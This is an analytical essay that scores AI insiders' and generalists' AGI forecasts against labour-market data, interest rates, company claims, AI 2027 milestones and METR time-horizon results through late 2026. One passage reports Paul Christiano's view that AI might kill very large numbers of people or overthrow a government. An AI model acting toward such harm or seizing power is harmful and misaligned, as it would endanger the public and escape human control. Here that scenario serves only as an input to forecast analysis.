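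Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages still grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

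The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI as an assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline. Critics have offered several other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Lambert and Schindler blame remote work, since many exposed jobs can be done from home and beginners may be harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for this using Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work in each occupation, and the gap remained.

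The gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI shrinks after adjusting for the education of each occupation's workers. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The two groups of occupations had also begun to diverge at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

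Evidence across countries is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. But a study of Denmark that Karger and colleagues cite found a decline among young workers that was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the decline should have been largest at the firms using it.

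Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment, and the overall unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026). Neither finding contradicts the payroll study, because graduates who can't get work as programmers may take other jobs. But if many of them do, they add to employment in the less exposed occupations, which makes the 19% gap larger than AI job losses alone would make it.

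Even if AI caused the whole gap, this would be weak evidence about AGI. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, and so far experienced workers have kept their jobs. Generalists also expect AI to do some of beginners' work. As a rough judgement, the result should favour the insiders by no more than 1.3 to one.

### What economists expect by 2030

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters for two sets of economic forecasts. The first figure in each cell is the group's unconditional median forecast, and the second is its forecast if AI reaches the rapid scenario by 2030.

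| US forecast for 2030 | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 3.7% |
| Yearly TFP growth | 1.2% / 2.0% | 1.2% / 1.9% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 61.0% / 59.1% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% |

The differences between the groups are too small for us to use GDP growth to decide which group to believe. Growth can help show whether progress was rapid, but not very reliably. With all their uncertainty combined, economists' 80% range for growth was 0.7% to 4.6% on their ordinary forecasts and 1.2% to 6.4% with rapid progress, so growth of 3% would fit both. In the rapid scenario, they also expected white-collar workers to remain about a fifth of the labour force and unemployment to be only about 6%.

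The growth forecasts are five-year averages, and two of the five years are nearly over. If growth averages 2.5% in 2025 and 2026, it would have to average 4.5% over the next three years to reach the superforecasters' 3.7%. Growth that high would be easier to notice than the table suggests.

Economists expected modest growth mainly because they expected AI to spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. If they are right, a country could have something close to AGI in 2030 without its growth figures showing it. If insiders are right that AI could do nearly all desk work, including reorganising firms around it, 3.3% growth seems far too low.

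### Whether interest rates reveal what investors expect

Financial markets can give earlier evidence than national statistics, because investors act on what they expect to happen. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to persuade them to lend.

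In a simple version of the theory, in which uncertainty stays the same:

change in real rate ≈ 2 × change in expected yearly consumption growth + change in yearly risk of extinction

If investors raised their growth forecast from 2% to 5% a year, real interest rates should rise by about six percentage points, twice the increase in expected growth. The factor of two is a common assumption about how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

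Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. But low rates are compatible with a fair chance of upheaval. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that, within 30 years, people will be either extinct or so rich that a bond's payment no longer matters to them. A 30-year bond is then worth 20% less, which raises its yield by only about 0.75 percentage points. A 50% chance of either outcome within ten years would raise a ten-year bond's yield by about seven points. Interest rates can therefore rule out that investors share the most dramatic insider views, but they can't distinguish moderate views from sceptical ones.

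Investors' reactions to news are also puzzling, because long-term interest rates have fallen on signs of faster AI progress, while the simple theory predicts that they would rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted an earlier AGI date.

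Under that theory, the average release either made investors expect consumption to grow 0.049 percentage points a year more slowly or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Both are hard to believe. If all 30 effects had lasted, the estimated yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by almost three percentage points in total.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI may mainly enrich wealthy people who save most of what they gain, which would push rates down. It may also make government debt safer by improving public finances. By contrast, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which the richest households will control most of the AI labour, and finds that rates should rise substantially beforehand. Because theories point in both directions, any change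 in rates is hard to interpret.

Interest rates could also rise without anyone expecting AGI. Furman notes that the AI boom is adding demand to an economy already at full employment, which pushes rates up. And bond yields reflect investors' forecasts, so generalists should update on them only as far as they trust bond investors to predict AI.

### Changes that should move each side by 2029

Productivity growth would persuade generalists if it were both much faster than now and spread across most industries. A jump in a few industries would not be enough, since the computer boom of the late 1990s raised total factor productivity growth by about 0.65 percentage points a year without anything like AGI. A jump during a recession or the recovery from one would not be enough either, since firms often cut hours faster than output in those periods.

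If the gap for young workers keeps widening as it did in the year to June 2026, it will be about 30% at the end of 2028. That would only continue the trend, so a similar gap among experienced workers would be better evidence.

The probabilities are rough judgements that assume no deliberate slowdown in AI and no recession.

| Result | Deadline | Insiders | Generalists | If it happens | If it does not |
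|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly US productivity growth stays below 3% in every quarter of 2027 | End of 2027 | 70% | 85% | 1.2 to 1 for generalists | 2 to 1 for insiders |
| The employment gap for exposed workers aged 22–25 reaches 30% | End of 2028 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 for insiders | 1.5 to 1 for generalists |
| Long-term US real interest rates are at least 2 points higher than at the end of 2026 | End of 2028 | 20% | 8% | 2.5 to 1 for insiders | About even |
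| Employment of workers aged 35–49 in the most exposed jobs falls at least 10% behind that of their peers | End of 2029 | 45% | 15% | 3 to 1 for insiders | 1.5 to 1 for generalists |
| US productivity grows at least 4% in a year, with gains in most industries | End of 2029 | 45% | 6% | 7.5 to 1 for insiders | 1.7 to 1 for generalists |

If neither of the last two results has appeared by the end of 2029, that should favour the generalists by about two to one. The two ratios shouldn't be multiplied, because AI that replaced experienced workers would probably also raise productivity. Their absence should count for less if the AI on sale in 2029 has only just become good enough to replace professionals, since most firms won't have had time to use it.

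## Insiders' dated predictions and how they turned out

National statistics may not settle much before the end of the decade, but some of the dates in insiders' predictions have already passed. Most of their predictions about what AI can do came true late or have not yet come true, while their revenue predictions were, if anything, too low. Several of the most important predictions are hard to score because only the company that made them can measure the result.

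### Ninety per cent of the code

To score a prediction fairly, we need its exact words, its date, the probability its author gave it and an independent measurement of the outcome. We also need to know what other people expected at the time, since an error that everyone made isn't evidence about insiders in particular.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what to build. People often quote this second statement as a firm forecast, despite the "may". Amodei gave no probability for either statement and did not say whose code he meant.

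Read most charitably, Amodei's prediction was about code at Anthropic. Seven months after he made it, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, and 90% only on a minority of teams. If Anthropic was at 50%, the prediction must have been further off for the software industry as a whole. Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and narrowed this to "many teams" only when Benioff pressed him. The 50% figure comes partly from private conversations, so outsiders can't check it either. By Anthropic's own count, Claude's share had passed 90% by September 2026, about a year after the deadline.

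This miss should lower Amodei's credibility slightly. Redwood Research interprets "three to six months" as a 65% chance within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of a miss. The miss therefore favors a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance over Amodei by 80 ÷ 35, or about 2.3 to one.

### The record so far

The table shows this prediction with seven others by insiders, including two from *AI 2027*.

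| Prediction | Made | Due | Result by early December 2026 | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed; true at Anthropic a year late | Anthropic |
| The leading AI company has run-rate revenue of $55 billion (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | End of 2026 | Hit early | Anthropic |
| China's government consolidates the country's AI projects (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Mid-2026 | Missed | Anyone |
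| An automated "research intern" (OpenAI) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Hit, according to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| AI handles most software engineering end to end (Amodei) | January 2026 | January 2027 | Unconfirmed | Nobody yet |
| "Powerful AI" (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Very likely to miss | Nobody yet |
| An automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open | Nobody yet |
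| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (Amodei) | 2025 | 2030 | Open | US government |

OpenAI's research intern is the most important prediction counted as correct, though no outsider has verified it. When Sam Altman announced the goal, he said that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach it. In March 2026, OpenAI was already describing the intern as a system for tasks that take a person a few days (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). It used nearly the same definition when it claimed success in September, so it did not loosen the definition at the last moment. But it had dropped Altman's detail that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips.

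The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that "can carry out" tasks of a few days might succeed nearly always or one time in ten. The success rates OpenAI has highlighted are for tasks of up to eight hours, and people had to step in on over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that succeeded. That is compatible with the word "intern", since interns need help too. The most direct evidence for the claim is an internal poll described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In it, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The claim is probably true in the loose sense that OpenAI intended, but it should change outsiders' views less than a verified result would.

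Anthropic made a much bolder prediction in March 2025, when it told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this as the only official AGI date from an AI company that Redwood knows of. The systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and Amodei's fuller description has millions of copies working for weeks at a time, at ten or more times human speed. This is harder to meet than LEAP's definition of AGI. Anthropic gave no probability, so Redwood took "we expect" to mean about 50%, and put its own estimate at 6%.

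In autumn 2025, Redwood Research also worked out the milestones to expect if Anthropic was right. By September 2026, agents would complete most engineering tasks that take people many months, and AI would make research engineers about five times as fast. OpenAI's agents fell far short of the first milestone in October, when they completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported that month would be well ahead of schedule, but task results deserve more weight than self-ratings.

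The sceptics were also wrong, but they predicted too little progress. Redwood Research argued that METR's long-run trend would bring the 50% time horizon to only 16 hours by the end of 2026, and the 80% horizon to only three hours. Claude Mythos Preview had reached both by May.

Amodei's jobs forecast is too vague to be proved wrong. He said that within five years AI might eliminate half of junior office jobs, and that US unemployment might rise to as much as 20%, according to Garicano's *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*. A rise from today's 4.1% to 6% would be consistent with the unemployment forecast. In November 2025 he expected significant effects within one to five years but said that their scale and timing were hard to predict, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*.

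In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Despite the headline, this doesn't refute the CEO's forecast for 2030, because nearly four of its five years remained.

### How fast reality is following *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to score than a chief executive's remarks because it contains many dated figures. Lifland and Kokotajlo grade it by its pace:

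pace = time the scenario allowed for a change ÷ time the change really took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October, so its valuation grew about a third as fast as predicted.

They estimated that progress in 2025 as a whole ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose by 2.5 points by the middle of the year, while the scenario had predicted 13. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion compared with $18 billion.

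The 65% depends a good deal on how they combined the results. They averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The result for time horizons also depends on which forecast they are compared with. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on their published graph, which contained an error.

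The uplift prediction scored worst. Lifland explained on Second Thoughts that he and his colleagues had mostly changed their minds about how much AI was helping, not about how fast that help was growing. Their starting estimate was too high because they wrote the scenario before METR found that AI tools had slowed developers down.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. Some of that increase may come from changes in how it scored predictions. It had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, and some old predictions about computing power. It had also begun to score uplift inside the companies separately from uplift for the public.

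The August grading found two clear misses. In the scenario, China's government had pulled the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and made computing power a priority, but there was no sign of this. The scenario was about right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind; the group estimates seven. The largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey the forecasters had chosen showed no increase, though they thought people were clearly more aware of AI and wondered whether they had picked a poor measure.

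The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 will get another mixed grade. It put the leading company's value at $2.5 trillion, and Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its IPO. A central path from the forecasters' model put the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, while METR's highest published value is just over three hours. But AI's contribution to research is on or ahead of schedule. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast, and Mowshowitz judges from METR's findings at Anthropic that this measure is several months ahead of schedule.

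### What 75% of the pace implies

The scenario allowed 21 months, from April 2025 to the start of 2027, for an Automated Coder to arrive. Dividing by the pace gives the real waiting time:

- At 75%, the wait is 28 months and the Automated Coder arrives around August 2027.
- At 60%, it is 35 months and the date is around March 2028.

The full range of 70–90% runs from March to October 2027.

These dates assume that the rest of the scenario will happen, only more slowly. The scenario's figures for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends, and a generalist can accept nearly all of them. The two sides disagree about the acceleration the scenario predicts after that. Progress could continue at 75% of the scenario's pace for two years and then fail to accelerate, so the grading supports the forecasters' understanding of 2025 much more than their predictions for 2027.

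The errors also look ordinary next to other forecasters' results. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. One participant, writing on Planned Obsolescence, had made both mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make bolder benchmark forecasts. The lower-than-expected scores therefore count slightly against them, though the higher-than-expected revenue counts in their favour.

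### Who gets quoted

Journalists quote the boldest leaders most, which makes insiders look less accurate than they are. Suppose the heads of ten laboratories expect AGI at dates spread evenly between 2027 and 2045, and it arrives in 2036. Their average forecast would be exactly right, but if newspapers had quoted only the boldest of them, readers would remember a forecast that was nine years too early.

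Remembering only the forecasts that came true can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Kokotajlo is well known partly because of a 2021 post about the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten credits with getting nearly everything right. Two of the events it got wrong, American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, happened earlier than he had predicted. This is an impressive record, but the praise comes from someone who worked with him on *AI 2027*, and people rarely revisit the posts from 2021 that turned out badly.

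Leaders also have commercial reasons to sound confident. Shah (2025) reports in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* that OpenAI gave its dates for the intern and the researcher on the day it announced a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. Even a warning about lost jobs can work as advertising to employers, because it implies that the product can do the work of junior staff.

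Insiders can fairly reply that their careful statements get less attention. In the talk where he made the prediction about code, Amodei gave "two years, three years, maybe four years" for AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners, or between March 2027 and March 2029. He was 70–80% confident and said that progress might stop within months. That same month, his company gave the government a considerably less cautious date.

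Commercial motives also explain less about people who don't run companies. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects AI to match or beat top experts in most fields around the end of 2027, according to Kiến Thức's *Nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic cảnh báo AI có thể xóa sổ việc*. He also wants the industry to slow to about a quarter of its present speed, which is hard to explain as product promotion. The AI Futures Project's forecasters say some researchers they respect give the same short timelines in private as in public. Private forecasts are probably more sincere than public ones, but outsiders can't score them unless someone records them with dates and publishes them later.

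### Predictions that fall due in 2027 and 2028

Redwood Research proposes the start of July 2027 as the date for judging Anthropic's prediction. If the prediction is right, AI should by then be able to do AI research without people, at least as fast as people could without AI, and to do most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If it obviously can't do any of this, the prediction will have failed.

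OpenAI's automated researcher needs a definition before March 2028. Altman said part of the goal was to "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the term to mean AI that handles entire research projects by itself, which would be a reasonable standard.

OpenAI is still some way from that. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Some of them developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

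The probabilities below are rough judgements that assume outside evaluators get access and nobody deliberately slows development. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. If there were a much longer pause, a missed prediction in 2028 would provide almost no evidence.

| Result | Deadline | Insiders | Generalists | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators confirm that AI can carry on a leading company's research without people | July 2027 | 20% | 2% | 10 to 1 for insiders | 1.2 to 1 for generalists |
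| Evaluators confirm that a leading company has an Automated Coder | March 2028 | 60% | 12% | 5 to 1 for insiders | About 2 to 1 for generalists |
| OpenAI announces that it has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 85% | 60% | 1.4 to 1 for insiders | Nearly 3 to 1 for generalists |
| Evaluators find that OpenAI's system completes most whole research projects they set it, without help | March 2028 | 60% | 15% | 4 to 1 for insiders | About 2 to 1 for generalists |

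An announcement by OpenAI that it had met the goal would be weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI will choose the definition and do the measuring. An admission that it had missed the goal would be more informative, because OpenAI has a strong incentive to claim success.

Sceptics' predictions should be checked too. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic might already contradict that, depending on what "meaningfully" means. Both sides could avoid this dispute by agreeing on a threshold now, such as AI speeding up progress across the whole industry by a factor of at least 1.5.

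## Whether either forecast can be refuted before 2030

Insiders run a much greater risk than generalists of looking clearly wrong by 2030. If someone forecasts AGI in 2028 and nothing like it exists two years later, people can see that the forecast has gone badly without arguing about benchmarks. Someone who forecasts AGI in 2047 can watch AI pass almost any test before 2030 and still say that the hardest part remains. Only AGI, or something very close to it, would clearly contradict the later date. This asymmetry comes from the dates, so it would exist even if both sides were equally honest.

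### If 2030 begins without an Automated Coder

Halstead's August forecast for the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Suppose a generalist gives it 15%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If there is no Automated Coder by then, the likelihood ratio favors the generalist by 85 ÷ 40, or about 2.1 to one. If there is one, the ratio favors the insider by 60 ÷ 15, or four to one.

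Someone who started out trusting both forecasts equally would put 80% of their trust in the insider forecast if AGI arrived before 2030, but only 68% in the generalist forecast if it did not. The same person should put the chance of non-arrival, the less informative result, at 62.5% (the average of the two forecasts' 40% and 85%).

If AGI hasn't arrived by a given date, that is weak evidence because Halstead spread his probability over decades. The table adds his figures for two other dates, again with invented figures for the generalist.

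| Deadline | Halstead | Generalist | If it arrives | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 for the insider | 1.8 to 1 for the generalist |
| January 2030 | 60% | 15% | 4 to 1 for the insider | 2.1 to 1 for the generalist |
| January 2035 | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 for the insider | 3 to 1 for the generalist |

Five more years of waiting would raise the ratio only from about two to about three. If no Automated Coder arrives, even a rival who had been certain of that outcome could not beat Halstead by much, because the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of arrival the forecaster gave. At 60%, the limit is 2.5 to one. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave 90% by April 2030, so he could lose by up to ten to one. His forecast is therefore far easier to refute than Halstead's, which makes it more useful as a test but doesn't make it more likely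 to be right.

Some alarming forecasts would lose little credibility if the events they describe didn't happen. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one. If the forecast gave events only a 20% chance of going that fast, slower progress is at most 1.25 times as likely on a sceptic's view as on the forecaster's. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a world in which AI kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government within six months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If he meant 10%, the absence of such a catastrophe by summer 2027 would be only about 1.1 times as likely on a sceptic's view as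 on his.

Halstead's August forecast also gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder before January 2030, and half of the remaining 40% falls before January 2035. If none exists in January 2030, an honest revision would therefore move his median from January 2029 to January 2035. To a critic that would look like an excuse, but it follows from the probabilities he had already given. The best general test of a revision is whether the forecaster said beforehand, in words or numbers, that such a result would lead to such a change.

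### Moving the date or the threshold

Insiders can change what AI must do to reach the milestone, as well as the date they predict for it. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and in April 2026 cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. The group had said it would update in both directions, but readers couldn't tell from that which model would lower the threshold, or by how much.

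A predicted date can appear to move when two forecasts concern different levels of ability. In August 2023 Dario Amodei said that within two or three years AI might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour of conversation. Early in 2025 he said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. Critics complained that his AGI was always two or three years away, but original science is much harder than talking like an educated person, and he had said in 2023 that the answer depended on the threshold. He also said that the geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If that means 95%, it is one of the most refutable forecasts any laboratory head has made, because their absence at the end of 2030 could count against him by up to 20 to one.

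Another defence is to assume that growth is faster than exponential. Suppose a time horizon doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings take 10.8 months instead of 12, a difference far too small for METR to detect. The first ten take 26 months instead of 40. Someone who expects this faster growth can therefore say for a long time that the acceleration will become visible later. Their belief becomes testable only if they name a date by which the two curves should differ measurably.

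Insiders also have reasons to set aside forecasters who disagree with them. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2081. By spring 2025, people who expected AGI soon were dismissing that estimate because it predated ChatGPT, because the same forecasters had badly misjudged the growth of computing power, and because their record was in near-term politics. The first two reasons are good, and the superforecasters seem to have agreed that the estimate was out of date, since their median in the 2026 LEAP survey was 2047. The two surveys defined AGI differently, so the true change may not be exactly 34 years. The third reason applies equally to any later superforecast, so anyone who relies on it should ignore superforecasters even if their next median is 2032.

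### Forecasts that a pause would void

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went "as fast as is technically feasible". Before that, its supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Its older and newer dates are therefore not strictly comparable.

The new condition makes sense, since a forecast of what engineers can do shouldn't fail because a government stopped them, but it makes the forecast harder to test. In 2026 OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, then in September announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Development that year was therefore slightly slower than was technically feasible, and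 nobody can observe how much further it would otherwise have gone.

A short pause can't explain a long delay. If every leading company stopped all its work for two weeks, the Automated Coder should arrive about two weeks later. If only one company stopped, the date might not change, because only one leading company has to reach the milestone. Slowdowns that last for years are harder to allow for. If the industry worked at half speed throughout 2028 and 2029, an insider could reasonably extend the forecast by a year, but a generalist could reply that AI progress had simply slowed.

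Companies and governments are more likely to intervene if AI is becoming dangerous. Suppose the chance of a long pause before 2030 is 40% if insiders are right about the technology and 15% if generalists are. A pause would then be evidence for the insiders' view, by a ratio of 2.7 to one, even though it would void their dated forecasts. Discarding every forecast that a pause interrupts will leave mostly cases in which AI progressed slowly, which is unfair to insiders.

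Lifland and colleagues are campaigning for a pause, or at least a much slower pace, which would stop anyone from scoring their forecast. Their campaigning isn't dishonest, but they should say now how a pause would change their dates. They can already calculate this with the August version of their model, which simulates the leading company's training run, partly to estimate what happens if policy restricts the available computing power.

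### What a passed benchmark proves

Generalists usually defend a late date by saying that the latest benchmark never measured general intelligence. In April 2025, one sceptic who predicted that AGI would be neither present nor imminent on 1 January 2030 pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy but on which every model then scored below 5%. The sceptic also said that even a score of 100% would not prove an AI to be AGI, and that a high score would show only incremental progress. Because the sceptic said this in advance, they can fairly refuse to call a high scorer AGI.

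A low score on a test is evidence against early AGI only if a high score would be evidence for it. Suppose a sceptic gives early AGI a 10% chance and thinks models are equally likely to do well or badly on a test over the next two years. If a bad result would lower the sceptic's estimate to 5%, a good one must raise it to 15%, because the two possible estimates have to average 10%.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model saturated ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, and the hardest FrontierMath problems. It also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for an earlier model. Insiders can cite the first two results as support, and generalists can cite the third, so it matters which results each side considered informative before the model's release.

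Raising the bar for AGI would be a worse defence. In spring 2025 a critic accused François Chollet, designer of the ARC puzzles, of claiming less for the first version once models had largely solved it. A defender pointed to an interview from June 2024, before that success, in which Chollet had stressed that even children could do the puzzles. That partly supports him, though calling a test easy for children is not quite the same as saying an AI could pass it without being intelligent. LEAP's definition of AGI is very demanding, but the institute wrote it down before asking for dates, so nobody can accuse the panel's members of raising the bar later if they keep to it.

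### Three readings of GPT-5

METR's first measurement of GPT-5, in August 2025, gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025), a running discussion of METR's results, readers noticed that the graph published with *AI 2027* showed the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. One called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve. Lifland replied that the curve was a simplified version of the group's model and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model. He apologised for the graph and accepted that it was reasonable to judge the group by it. The reader was right about the published curve, since the record 80% horizon was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. Lifland's defence of the underlying model had some merit, as the model's later grading showed, but readers who saw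 the graph in April 2025 could not have known that he would prefer another path.

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* drew the opposite lesson from the same measurement. It argued that GPT-5 "perfectly fits" the exponential trend and warned that a disappointing launch would give sceptics a false sense of security. Both readings fit the data, because GPT-5 was on the ordinary exponential trend but well below the faster curve. Whether the result supported or weakened the insiders' forecasts depended on which curve they had predicted.

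Greenblatt gave a third reading in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He wrote that very fast progress might have produced an eight-hour horizon by then, and concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before. He chose the eight-hour figure after GPT-5's release, so it only weakly supports his conclusion. Before the release, however, he had given a median forecast of 2 hours 45 minutes, about 1.8 times the horizon of OpenAI's earlier o3 model. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at only 1.5 times o3's, but when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the ratio rose to about 1.8, almost exactly what he had predicted. That revision removed part of the reason for changing an AGI date because GPT-5 fell short of expectations.

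Cole Wyeth, a commenter in the same discussion, made a sceptical forecast that did fail. He expected time horizons to fall behind even METR's slower trend before they reached 8 to 16 hours. In October 2025 he read Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes as support for this, though he added that he might soon be wrong. Four months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. If horizons had doubled every seven months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have been just over three hours. His forecast was much better than most sceptical claims because he specified the range that would refute it.

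### Reactions to METR's November reports

In November 2026 several people said that METR's findings had not surprised them, but they meant very different findings. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz was not surprised by the speed-up at Anthropic. Both may be right, since AI could be speeding up well-specified research while remaining poor at judgement. But a claim not to be surprised is little evidence for a person's view unless they gave the result a high probability beforehand.

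The AI Futures Project could not make that claim, because its published model had given a speed-up as large as METR's less than a 4% chance. The result would favour the forecast of a generalist who had given it a 20% chance by more than five to one. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless shortened their timelines, which sceptics may find suspicious after such a bad miss. The August model supports this change, because it had already implied that a large speed-up would mean much shorter timelines. Among its simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That does not make the date reliable, since it comes from the least likely few per cent of simulations in a model that had just failed.

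Some sceptics answered METR with a different explanation of the same facts. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much of the acceleration came from AI. If faster growth in inputs caused it, progress should slow when that growth slows, and sceptics should say now how large a slowdown they expect.

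Naam's main objection is that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents do in real work. He did not invent it to explain away METR's results, since METR itself had reported in August 2025 that agents often wrote code that worked but nobody could use without changes, as Transformer noted at the time. Naam also relies on figures that OpenAI updates, so new data could prove him wrong.

Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* describes a more basic disagreement about which evidence to trust. People who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, he writes, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. One of his critics pointed instead to exponential growth in METR's time horizons and the ECI. If each side can choose its indicators after seeing the results, neither will have to change its mind. Market indicators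 are a reasonable choice, but those who prefer them should say what level of revenue or productivity would count as abnormal.

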